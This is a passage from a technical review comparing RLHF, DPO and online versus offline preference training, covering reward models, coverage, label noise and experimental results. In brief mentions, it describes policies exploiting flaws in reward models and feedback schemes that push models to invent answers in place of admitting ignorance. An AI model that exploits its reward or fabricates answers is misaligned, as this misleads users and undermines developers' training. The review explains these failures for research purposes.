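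Feedback on the model's own answers avoids this because the score depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. A guess that is right one time in ten scores −2.6 on average, so training favours admitting ignorance. Answering is better than saying "I don't know" only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. Goldberg suggested roughly this kind of reward, and Vempala proposes a similar one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Vempala adds that if "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, guessing is always the better choice, so badly designed feedback makes the model invent more answers. The model also has to say "I don't know" occasionally before feedback can reward it, and Goldberg thought some SFT might be needed first.

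This is an argument for feedback, which doesn't require PPO or a similar algorithm. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, including online DPO and fine-tuning on the best samples. These methods don't all work equally well here, though. If a developer samples 16 answers and trains on the best one, a model whose guesses are right 10% of the time will guess correctly at least once in about 81% of cases, and it will learn to imitate lucky guesses. Online DPO on random pairs does better, because "I don't know" beats such a guess 90% of the time. But a comparison doesn't record how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know", so training would favour guessing once the model was right more than half the time.

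According to The Decoder, Schulman saw the same weakness in OpenAI's reward models, which predicted only which of two answers was better. He also said that annotators often lack the information to check a claim and approve whatever sounds convincing. The argument assumes that the scorer can recognise an invented answer, the assumption that most often fails with human preference data. For example, Anthropic's annotators tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty.

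Readers of Goldberg's note raised other doubts. One pointed out that in OpenAI's results, InstructGPT models trained only with SFT invented facts less often than those trained with PPO. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. A third questioned whether fine-tuning leaves a model's stored facts unchanged, since the model may learn the new fact if fine-tuning updates all its parameters.

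This argument is relevant to one of the four questions raised by DPO, whether a model needs feedback on its own outputs. It gives a good reason to think that a model needs this feedback for factual answers and for hedging. The argument is much weaker for warmth or length, since a model can learn to imitate a warm reply without storing any particular fact.

### No new human judgements

Other researchers have argued that the reinforcement learning stage is redundant. *RLHF without RL*, an article on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, notes that no new human preferences enter during optimisation, because the language model writes the responses and the reward model's scores come from choices that annotators have already made.

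Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. Ten thousand labels, each a choice between two responses, carry at most 10,000 bits of information about what people prefer. A reward model fitted to these labels can score millions of new responses, but the scores add no information about those preferences.

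Schulman described the method in similar terms in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL. He called it a kind of offline reinforcement learning because the comparisons are fixed, and said that the reward model stands in for the human rater, the only unknown part of the system. The developer gets new information by collecting comparisons of the updated policy's responses. By then, he said, the policy has exploited some of the reward model's flaws, and the reward model's scores may be inaccurate for the text the policy now produces.

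The inequality limits how much a policy can learn about people, but it doesn't determine how easily the policy can learn it. Swamy and colleagues note that a Sudoku puzzle with one solution already contains everything needed to solve it, yet filling in a few more squares makes it easier. Fresh samples could likewise make learning easier. In theory, a developer could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling, but there are far too many possible responses to do this in practice.

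The argument also assumes that every score comes from one fixed set of labels. Developers often use other sources, for example by running a program to see whether it works or by using a reward model trained on another company's annotations. But if a developer has only one set of pairs, neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples can add human judgement, so any benefit must come from making better use of the labels.

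### When RLHF and DPO give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also proved that RLHF and direct training on the pairs give the same policy under certain conditions. In a simple example, the reference model is equally likely to write a warm or a blunt reply, β is 1, and 80% of annotators prefer the warm one. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the warm reply log 4, or 1.39, points higher. The optimal policy for that reward makes the warm reply four times as likely as the blunt one, so it writes the warm reply 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the two probabilities directly until the implicit rewards differ by 1.39, which also gives the warm reply a probability of 80%.

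The general proof uses a standard property of maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the estimate that makes the observed data most probable. If a coin lands heads 70 times in 100, a statistician gets the same answer by estimating the probability of heads directly as 0.7 or by estimating the odds as 7 to 3 and converting them to a probability.

Any policy defines a reward: the log-probability it gives to a response. If the available reward models are exactly the set of these log-probability functions, fitting a reward model to the preference pairs selects the same function as fitting a policy to them directly. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the reward. Because the reward is already the log-probability of the directly fitted policy, the search returns that same policy.

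The result holds for any number of pairs, however narrow their range. It depends on three conditions:

- The reward models and the policies can represent the same functions.
- The developer finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- Training has no reference model, only a bonus for varied responses. A companion theorem brings the reference model back and shows that RLHF matches DPO, provided that the best of all possible policies is one the developer's model can represent.

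Developers rarely find the exact optimum, because they stop training early or restrict it in other ways. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that such limits can obscure DPO's connection to the RLHF objective. The condition that the reward model and the policy represent the same functions often fails too. For example, InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

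A reward model and a policy have different things to learn, even when they are the same size. Given a finished reply to a panicking speaker, a reward model may only have to detect whether the reply acknowledges the stress. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probabilities must reflect how often each opening leads to a good reply. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO policy therefore has to learn the reward combined with the reference model's tendencies. Swamy and colleagues similarly suspect that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, and tested this in training experiments.

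Shi and colleagues worked out which method wins, given unlimited data, when one or both models are too limited:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
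| No | No | Either can win. If both models cover the same functions, RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and online DPO won when most of the reward model was frozen. Whether a developer needs a separate reward model therefore depends on which is weaker, the policy or the reward model. The last row of the table is some evidence that fresh samples help. In the theory, however, true human preferences determine the label on each fresh pair, so online DPO's advantage may come partly from new information about what people prefer.

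Limited data could favour a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues analysed a task with two-token responses, where only k of d features determine how good the first token is. With n comparisons, a reward model trained to find those few features has an error of around k log d / n. DPO's error can't fall below about d/n, because the reference model's tendencies make many other features relevant to the policy. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

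This calculation gives RLHF only limited support. Searching for the best small set of features takes a lot of computation, and the proven error bound for a faster method is √(k log d / n), which is too weak to establish an advantage at the sample sizes for which Shi and colleagues proved the limit on DPO. Ordinary reward model training uses neither method.

### Responses that nobody compared

A third argument is that fresh samples guard against the drift towards unjudged responses that the DPO loss allows. Suppose again that annotators never see the plain reply, and that 80% of them prefer the warm reply to the blunt one. Two of the many policies that fit these labels are:

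| Reply | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Blunt | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Plain, never compared | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both policies generate the warm reply four times as often as the blunt one, so they have the same DPO loss. But policy B generates the warm reply no more often than the reference model did, and more than doubles the probability of the plain reply, which nobody judged. We can't tell from the labels which policy is better. At β = 1, policy A is optimal if the plain reply's true reward is 0.47 below the warm reply's, and policy B is optimal if it is 0.92 above.

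The problem gets worse if each pair has only one label, because the DPO loss then keeps pushing the blunt reply's probability towards zero. Hu and colleagues point out that the resulting optimum does not depend on the reference model at all. In practice, early stopping and other limits on training can still keep the policy close to where it started.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed the problem in terms of coverage, which measures how well the reference model's responses span those that another policy might write. They proved that DPO needs global coverage, which means that for every possible policy and response, the probability of the response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model must stay below some constant C. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C times its typical error on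 the reference model's responses. A language model usually gives every response some probability, so C is finite. But among roughly 10^255 possible responses of 50 tokens, at least one has a probability of about 10^-255 or less, so C must be at least about 10^255, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful.

If coverage fails completely, DPO can fit the pairs almost perfectly and still do infinitely badly on the objective. Suppose the reference model never writes the plain reply, and the ideal policy writes the warm one 80% of the time and the blunt one 20%. If DPO's implicit rewards for both are 0.1 too low, their probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.18. The plain reply gets the remaining 0.10, which makes the KL penalty infinite because the reference model gives that reply zero probability.

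RLHF needs only local coverage, which requires the ratio to stay reasonably small for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it would penalise a drift towards the plain reply. But this proof assumes that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. Song and colleagues concede that with unlimited scores the same counterexample would defeat RLHF, but they defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. The assumption limits the policy's KL divergence to 2R/β, which is still a loose limit. With R = 1 and β = 0.05 it is 40, while a DPO model with 1.4 billion parameters reached 45 in their experiments.

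The assumption about limits also explains why this result is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' theorems, in which coverage makes no difference. The labels allow a reward model to score the plain reply 0.92 above the warm one, and reinforcement learning on those scores would produce policy B. RLHF is therefore safer only if the reward model's estimate for an unfamiliar reply is more accurate, or at least more conservative, than the estimate implicit in the DPO policy.

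### Replies to the coverage argument

The example with policies A and B treats each reply as separate, but a real model uses the same parameters to produce every reply. Training on one pair therefore affects replies outside it, sometimes for the better. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, a model places blunt, plain and warm replies at equal steps along a single scale of warmth and starts out writing each a third of the time. Annotators see only the blunt and plain replies and prefer the plain one. If training moves the model along the scale until the plain reply leads the blunt one by one point, the probabilities become 0.09 for blunt, 0.24 for plain and 0.67 for warm. Both replies in the pair are now less likely. This is the right outcome if people like warmth but a mistake if they think the plain reply is warm enough, and the data can't show which is true because annotators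 never saw the warm reply.

A developer can also add a penalty for drift. In hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), Song and colleagues combine the DPO loss on fixed pairs with a KL penalty that they estimate on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. The KL divergence is 0.15 for policy A and 0.32 for policy B, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of A. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO needs no reward model or value model, but it keeps part of the reinforcement learning because it needs fresh samples and reduces the penalty with the same kind of gradient as REINFORCE.

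Swamy and colleagues doubt that drift explains the whole difference between online and offline methods. They note that HyPO still does worse than fully online methods, and that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks with no explicit penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Hu and colleagues avoid fresh samples altogether. One version of their method, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), minimises the average of

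log( 1 + π(y_r | x) / π(y_c | x) ) − λ · log π(y | x)

where y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses and y is an unlabelled response from the reference model. The left-hand term fits the labels, while the term with λ keeps probability on responses that the reference model tends to write. The developer can generate all of those before training starts. Policies A and B fit the labels equally well, but of all the policies that match the 80% split, A has the lowest penalty because it leaves the plain reply at 0.20.

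EXPO's penalty is weaker than PPO's or HyPO's when a policy starts producing replies that the reference model never produces. In the earlier case, where the plain reply had a reference probability of zero and gained about 0.10 in probability, EXPO's penalty before multiplying by λ would rise by only 0.1, while the penalty in PPO or HyPO would be infinite.

EXPO is also designed to produce each response about as often as people's preferences warrant, whereas the RLHF objective concentrates on the single best response when β is small. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO reproduced those proportions at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO gave almost all the probability to the most preferred response.

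A second version of EXPO needs only the labelled pairs. It pulls the policy's preference between the two responses in each pair towards a weighted average of the human label and the reference model's preference. This doesn't solve the coverage problem, because it gives policies A and B the same loss. Yet both versions achieved higher win rates than DPO when Hu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons. Better control of unjudged responses therefore probably doesn't account for all of EXPO's improvement.

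## Training experiments that compare the methods

The first comparisons changed several things at once. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions by searching the web, then tried two ways of improving it with a reward model. People preferred the version trained with reinforcement learning to the imitation-trained one 58% of the time. They preferred best-of-64 sampling, in which the imitation-trained model wrote 64 answers to every question and the reward model picked one, 68% of the time. *LIMA* (2023) tested imitation alone by training a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *LIMA* didn't train a version of the same model on preferences, so its results don't show what feedback would have added.

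In 2024, researchers compared PPO with DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that Xu and colleagues found PPO better than DPO when PPO was carefully tuned. It also reports that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found an 8% improvement from better preference data and a 2.5% improvement from switching from DPO to PPO. Neither comparison shows which parts of PPO helped.

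Two other groups compared online and offline training that year. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the online advantage, rejected most of them, and concluded that a policy learns more from responses it is likely to generate. Tajwar and colleagues found that online methods do better than offline ones when the responses with the highest reward are unlike those in the fixed pairs.

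### DPO on both sides

Swamy and colleagues removed the change of algorithm by using DPO for both the offline and the online version. Their own theorems predict a tie under ideal conditions, which made the experiment a test of whether those conditions hold. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on about 117,000 examples, each model went through one of two procedures:

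- **Offline.** The team ran one pass of DPO on about 93,000 human-labelled pairs.
- **Online.** They trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model with one extra layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the team ran DPO on the top and bottom summaries.

Both versions had the same learning rate, batch size and β. GPT-4o compared summaries of 600 posts, and the team repeated the training with three random seeds. The online version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the team used all the human pairs or only a small fraction.

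This procedure was only loosely "online", because the policy generated all its summaries before training began. It was a single round of DPO on newly sampled pairs. The advantage therefore didn't depend on continuous sampling, or on PPO, a value model or any other part of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Extra training steps can't explain the result either, because both versions took the same number. Swamy and colleagues also compared two passes of offline DPO with one offline pass followed by one online round, and the online round again did better. The reward model therefore helped even though DPO had already trained on the same pairs. To check that the policy wasn't just learning GPT-4o's preferences, they calculated the training objective directly, combining the fit to the human choices with the KL penalty, and found that the online round improved that too.

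The version that generated new summaries used more computation. It required training a reward model and generating and scoring about 2.3 million summaries, 25 for each of 93,000 prompts. The result shows that a developer can get more out of the same human labels by using more computation.

### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap before proposing their own. The data processing inequality rules out the first, that fresh samples carry new information about people. They also doubted that the KL penalty explained the gap, because it remained when both versions had the same penalty.

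Another possibility is that offline training is harder to optimise. Xu and colleagues had argued this after comparing DPO with PPO, but here the optimiser was the same. A subtler version, the Sudoku argument, is that redundant samples make a good policy easier to find. If so, adding more of them should help further. The team added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate barely changed. This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because the original 93,000 prompts may already have provided all the benefit that redundant samples can give.

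The team tested the explanation that reward models are simply better at learning from varied data, and took the result as evidence against it. The human pairs contained summaries from many different models, so the team built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy.

In the same test, when the online round started from the SFT model, it only roughly matched offline DPO. Most of the online advantage at that stage disappeared once the fixed pairs contained the model's own summaries, as we would expect if much of the original gap came from training on other models' text. The comparison somewhat favours the offline version, because GPT-4o supplied its labels as well as the final verdicts.

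The fifth explanation is that reward models are better than policies at judging unfamiliar text. The team built three scorers from the same starting model and the same human pairs: an ordinary reward model, one that used the policy's log-probabilities as scores, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs, the ordinary reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each scorer picked the best of many new summaries. The reward model was therefore already better on familiar text, which may explain its success on new text. This doesn't explain why it learns more from the same pairs.

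### Judging as an easier task than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that learning to judge responses well is simpler than learning to write good ones. In their maze example, a model can learn to judge routes by learning only that those which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all the others, but to walk the maze it must learn which way to turn in every square. A DPO policy has to learn the turns because its probabilities also serve as its reward.

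A reward model and a policy of the same size can in principle represent equally complicated functions, but neural networks tend to find simple functions first and with less data. On this account, the first stage of RLHF produces a simple reward model. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches among all policies. The team proved that DPO restricted to the smaller set would match RLHF under certain assumptions, but they know of no practical way to impose that restriction without first training a reward model.

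They then looked for evidence that could prove them wrong:

- **Reward model size.** If judging summaries is easy, a small judge should be enough. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked nearly as good summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.
- **Two-word summaries.** With only a word or two to write, writing should be about as easy as judging. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The online round improved on offline DPO by about one point at most.
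- **Word overlap as the reward.** The team replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L scores. A judge would have to know the text of the human-written summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. The online round brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO brought a little, so the scores had not reached a ceiling.

Only this explanation predicted all three results, but the last two tests don't clearly distinguish it from the others. A fixed dataset covers far more of the possible two-word summaries than of the 50-token ones, so an explanation based on coverage also predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, each offline pair was the best and worst of 25 summaries by the SFT model, so offline DPO already had two of the online version's advantages, the model's own text and a strong contrast within each pair.

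The theory also predicts that the gap will close once there are enough human labels to determine the right policy everywhere. The gap stayed constant across dataset sizes, but 93,000 pairs may be far too few to close it.

### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that DPO's implicit reward is usually less accurate than a separate reward model, but they dispute that this is because the policy has to learn both to write responses and to judge them.

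Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B to tell real Hamiltonian cycles from false ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. On new examples, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the separate one 98.0%. Yet the model behind the implicit reward couldn't write a single correct cycle, even for networks in its training set.

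This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, and a response can become many times more likely while remaining extremely rare. A model can score correct answers at least δ above wrong ones without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one in 10²⁰ chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model's chance could still be only about two in 10¹⁶.

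Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's sensitivity to exact wording. Training a model with DPO on a reply that begins "Yes" makes that word more likely, but may make another way of agreeing, such as "Absolutely", less likely. A separate reward model scores a hidden representation of the whole response, and replies with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

One experiment trained four small models to prefer agreement to disagreement, using four hand-written replies of each kind. The separate reward models and the implicit ones both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the separate models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones almost always preferred disagreement and were right about 2% of the time.

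The difference was smaller with realistic data. In tests with UltraFeedback and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models usually did better than implicit rewards on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated ones. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better. Separate reward models therefore tend to handle changes in wording better, which matters for preference data because many different wordings can express the same tone.

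The cycle experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good responses before it can judge them. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that a good policy takes more data to learn than a good judge, because Razin and colleagues measured how well the models judged, while Swamy and colleagues mostly measured how well the trained policies wrote. If anything, the experiment is a reason for caution about DPO, since it shows that a model can fit preferences almost perfectly without getting better at producing what people prefer.

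### A reward model without fresh samples

The online version in the Pythia experiment had both a separate reward model and new responses. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to give offline training a separate reward model without new responses. They complained that Tang's and Tajwar's groups had both overlooked the quality of the reward model.

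DP3O trains a reward model on the fixed preference pairs, then uses its predictions to soften the labels for DPO. Suppose an annotator chose the warm reply over the blunt one, and the reward model puts the chance of that choice at 70%. Ordinary DPO trains towards 100%, while DP3O trains towards 85% if it weights the label and the prediction equally. The policy learns which choices were close without anyone having to generate new responses.

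Zhang and colleagues tested this on 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained a larger reward model, based on Mistral-7B, to stand in for true human preferences, and used it to relabel the training pairs and judge the finished policies. The iterative DPO runs had three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new responses per prompt. Each win rate below is the average of two comparisons, one of them against the responses that the dataset marks as chosen.

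| Method | Separate reward model | Fresh samples | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Yes | No | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO and 42% faster. It is faster, but the win rates suggest that it closed about half the gap to iterative DPO. If so, softening the labels on the fixed pairs with a reward model added almost five points, and iterative DPO's remaining five-point advantage probably came from generating new responses and picking the best and worst of eight. The results were worse when the softened labels came from a DPO policy's implicit reward, so the kind of reward model also mattered.

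The order changed when the team added errors to the labels:

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse with every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. Its reward model had learned mostly noise, and each round trained the policy on that model's most extreme mistakes. DP3O also used the bad reward model, but only to adjust labels on existing responses. The 30% condition is plausible, since the agreement rate in Anthropic's project is consistent with errors in about a quarter of labels. So in practice, the case for fresh samples depends on how good the labels are.

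The team also trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers to general instructions. With Mistral-7B, DP3O's length-adjusted win rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, it was 19.3%, compared with 18.2%. But the team copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so differences between the two set-ups could explain gains this small.

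### Online DPO against PPO and GRPO

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm by comparing it with online preference methods that used the same reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 170,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and, separately, on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, then used GPT-5.2 to compare the trained models with the SFT model. Skywork, a reward model not used in training, also scored the responses to Anthropic's prompts. The table omits SimPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

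| Method | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Skywork score, Anthropic's data | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 | 69.1% |
| Offline IPO | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.8% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 7.5 | 68.9% |
| Online IPO | 83.4% | 8.9 | 74.8% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.5% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.6 | 69.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 74.2% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 9.0 | 69.6% |

No family of methods wins consistently. PPO's win rate on Anthropic's data varied by about three points between random seeds, as much as most of the differences in that column. A method may also score higher only because it moved further from the reference model, so the team varied the strength of the KL penalty to compare methods at equal distances from it. At equal distances, the online preference methods and the reinforcement learning algorithms were nearly indistinguishable. This is the most direct evidence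 that the algorithm adds little once the samples and the reward model are the same.

The near-tie between offline and online DPO on Anthropic's data is harder to reconcile with the gap of 10 to 12 points on Reddit summaries. GPT-5.2 judged the offline model slightly better, while the Skywork reward model scored the online one higher. Label noise may explain part of the difference. Annotators agreed poorly on Anthropic's pairs, and Zhang's experiment shows how a reward model trained on bad labels can cancel the benefit of new samples. The experiments also used different models, tasks and tuning, and no single experiment has varied these one at a time.

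He and colleagues also tested the effect of training offline DPO too far. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its implicit reward kept getting better at predicting human choices on held-out pairs, but the quality of its responses peaked and then fell. With GRPO, the reward score and the win rate rose together over the range they tested, but DPO had the higher win rate while the policy was still close to the reference model. Offline pairs seem to work better for small adjustments than for large ones.

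The team's own method, Ultra-DPO, combines the ordinary DPO loss with an update on fresh responses, which it scores with the policy's implicit reward. It had the best result in every column, including a win rate of 87.8% on Anthropic's data. If that holds up, fresh samples can help without a separate reward model. But the gain over offline DPO was only 3.5 points, and researchers usually understand their own method better than the ones they compare it with.

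*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about algorithms but a different one about fresh samples. Online DPO did slightly better than GRPO, and both clearly beat offline DPO, which trains without fresh samples. This was true both on tasks with checkable answers and on WildChat prompts, where an existing reward model provided the scores and GPT-4o was the judge.

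A "semi-online" version, which updated the copy of the model that writes the responses only every few training steps, also clearly beat offline DPO. On the WildChat prompts, it updated that copy every 5 or 10 steps, and waiting 100 steps made training unstable. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) likewise found that DPO on the policy's own responses beat DPO on older ones, but warned that existing methods can get worse with more rounds.

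### Where GRPO beats DPO

GRPO beats DPO more clearly on tasks that a program can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) compared the two methods on following precise instructions of this kind. It started from two 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, one trained only with SFT and one also trained with DPO. The new DPO training used two responses to each prompt, one that met every requirement and one that missed at least one. GRPO used the same prompts and checking programs, and scored higher than DPO on both tests from both starting models. Applying GRPO to the model already trained with DPO gave the best results.

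This is evidence about length and format when users state them explicitly. It provides little evidence about unstated preferences, such as how long an answer should be by default. GRPO also sampled new responses throughout training, while the other method used fixed pairs, so GRPO's win could come from its samples or its algorithm.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put many methods into one codebase and trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. Each cell shows the percentage of test answers marked correct:

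| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO variant | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run |

The GRPO variant trailed DPO slightly at 0.5 billion parameters and led it by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion. Li didn't run it on the two larger models, so the study can't show whether the advantage of reinforcement learning holds for larger models. SimPO went from worst to best as model size increased, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from small models.

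These scores partly measure format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% when the marking accepted any recognisable answer and 10.7% when it required the standard format. The spread between methods at 1.5 billion parameters shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5 on a harder mathematics test. The methods may have differed mainly in how well they taught the model to lay out an answer, which makes the study more relevant to style than its mathematical subject suggests.

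Li also trained 20 versions of the DPO loss with five random seeds each, 100 runs in all. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points. The choice of DPO version therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of data or model size, at least for a small model on this task.

### The cost of fresh samples

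Most of these experiments give each method the same prompts or the same number of training steps, but the methods can still use different amounts of resources. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that training with PPO takes four to eight times the resources that simpler methods need. In Zhang's experiment, iterative DPO took nearly three times as long as DPO.

Even methods of the same family can differ in how much computation they use. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compared three methods that collect new preference comparisons in rounds. With the same 20,000 prompts per round, XPO generated 16 responses per prompt and the other two generated eight. DENPO, the method the paper proposes, generated fewer responses than XPO but trained the policy twice per round, which offset some of the reduction in computation. The paper also reports experiments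 at nearly equal GPU time, in which DENPO did well, but each was a single run and none included PPO or GRPO.

The cost argument is strongest for agents that use outside services. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies research agents, which answer difficult questions through many rounds of web searches. Training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The paper estimates that two other teams spent more than $2,900 and $4,300 on searches.

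OffSeeker was trained without online reinforcement learning. Its training began with SFT of Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful research by stronger models. The resulting agent then attempted each task several times, a language model scored the attempts, and the two best were paired with the two worst. This gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. No people judged the attempts, so the experiment tests the training method rather than the use of human preferences.

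DPO improved OffSeeker on all six tests, but only by one to four points. Most of the improvement came from SFT. On a test of hard searches in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6, ahead of the 25.5 scored by WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size that was trained with reinforcement learning. WebExplorer, which is the same size as OffSeeker and was also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 31.8 on that test and beat OffSeeker on two others.

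Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", but their results don't show that it adds nothing. They never trained the same agent fully with both online reinforcement learning and offline training, and the results they collected from other teams are mixed. Reinforcement learning raised one 30-billion-parameter agent's score on the Chinese test from 28.3 to 44.1 but slightly lowered a 9-billion-parameter agent's score, from 15.7 to 15.1. They list a search cost of zero for offline training, which appears to leave out the searches that produced the SFT records.

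### Which ingredient each experiment isolates

An experiment can answer one of the four questions about RLHF only if the other ingredients stay the same. Few do this completely:

| Comparison | Ingredient that changed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker before and after DPO, Zhou and colleagues | Feedback on the model's own outputs | Extra training |
| DPO and DP3O, Zhang and colleagues | Separate reward model | Softer labels |
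| DP3O and iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues | Fresh samples | Stronger contrast within pairs, harder labels |
| Offline and online DPO, Swamy and colleagues | Reward model and fresh samples together | Stronger contrast within pairs |
| Online DPO and PPO, RLOO or GRPO, He and colleagues | Reinforcement learning algorithm | Pairs instead of scores |
| DPO and GRPO, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* | Fresh samples and algorithm together | Pairs instead of scores |

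Of the three factors, the choice of algorithm has been tested most cleanly and shows the smallest effect. The effects of a separate reward model and of fresh samples are harder to separate, because a developer usually needs a reward model to label fresh samples. Only Zhang's experiment separates them, and it used one small model and a simulated annotator.

None of the policies in the table had more than 8 billion parameters, and Li's results show that rankings can reverse between small models and slightly larger ones. Although people supplied many of the training labels, only language models, reward models or automatic checks judged the trained policies. A method that produces summaries that GPT-4o rates highly could therefore look better than it would to a human reader. Results can depend heavily on the judge, as they did when GPT-5.2 and the Skywork reward model gave conflicting assessments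 of offline DPO.

Poor tuning can bias these comparisons in favor of either method. Xu's group found that PPO needs careful tuning to do well, so a hastily tuned PPO baseline makes DPO look good. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively and got much higher scores than earlier papers had reported, mainly after lowering the learning rate. Some of the advantage those papers found for online methods may have come from a badly tuned DPO baseline.

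## Experiments on how many annotations are needed

Experiments that compare PPO, DPO and their relatives usually fix the number of human labels and vary the training method. A developer planning a budget needs experiments that vary the labels. Researchers often describe the amount of human feedback behind RLHF as small, but the best-documented projects differ almost a hundredfold in how much they collected:

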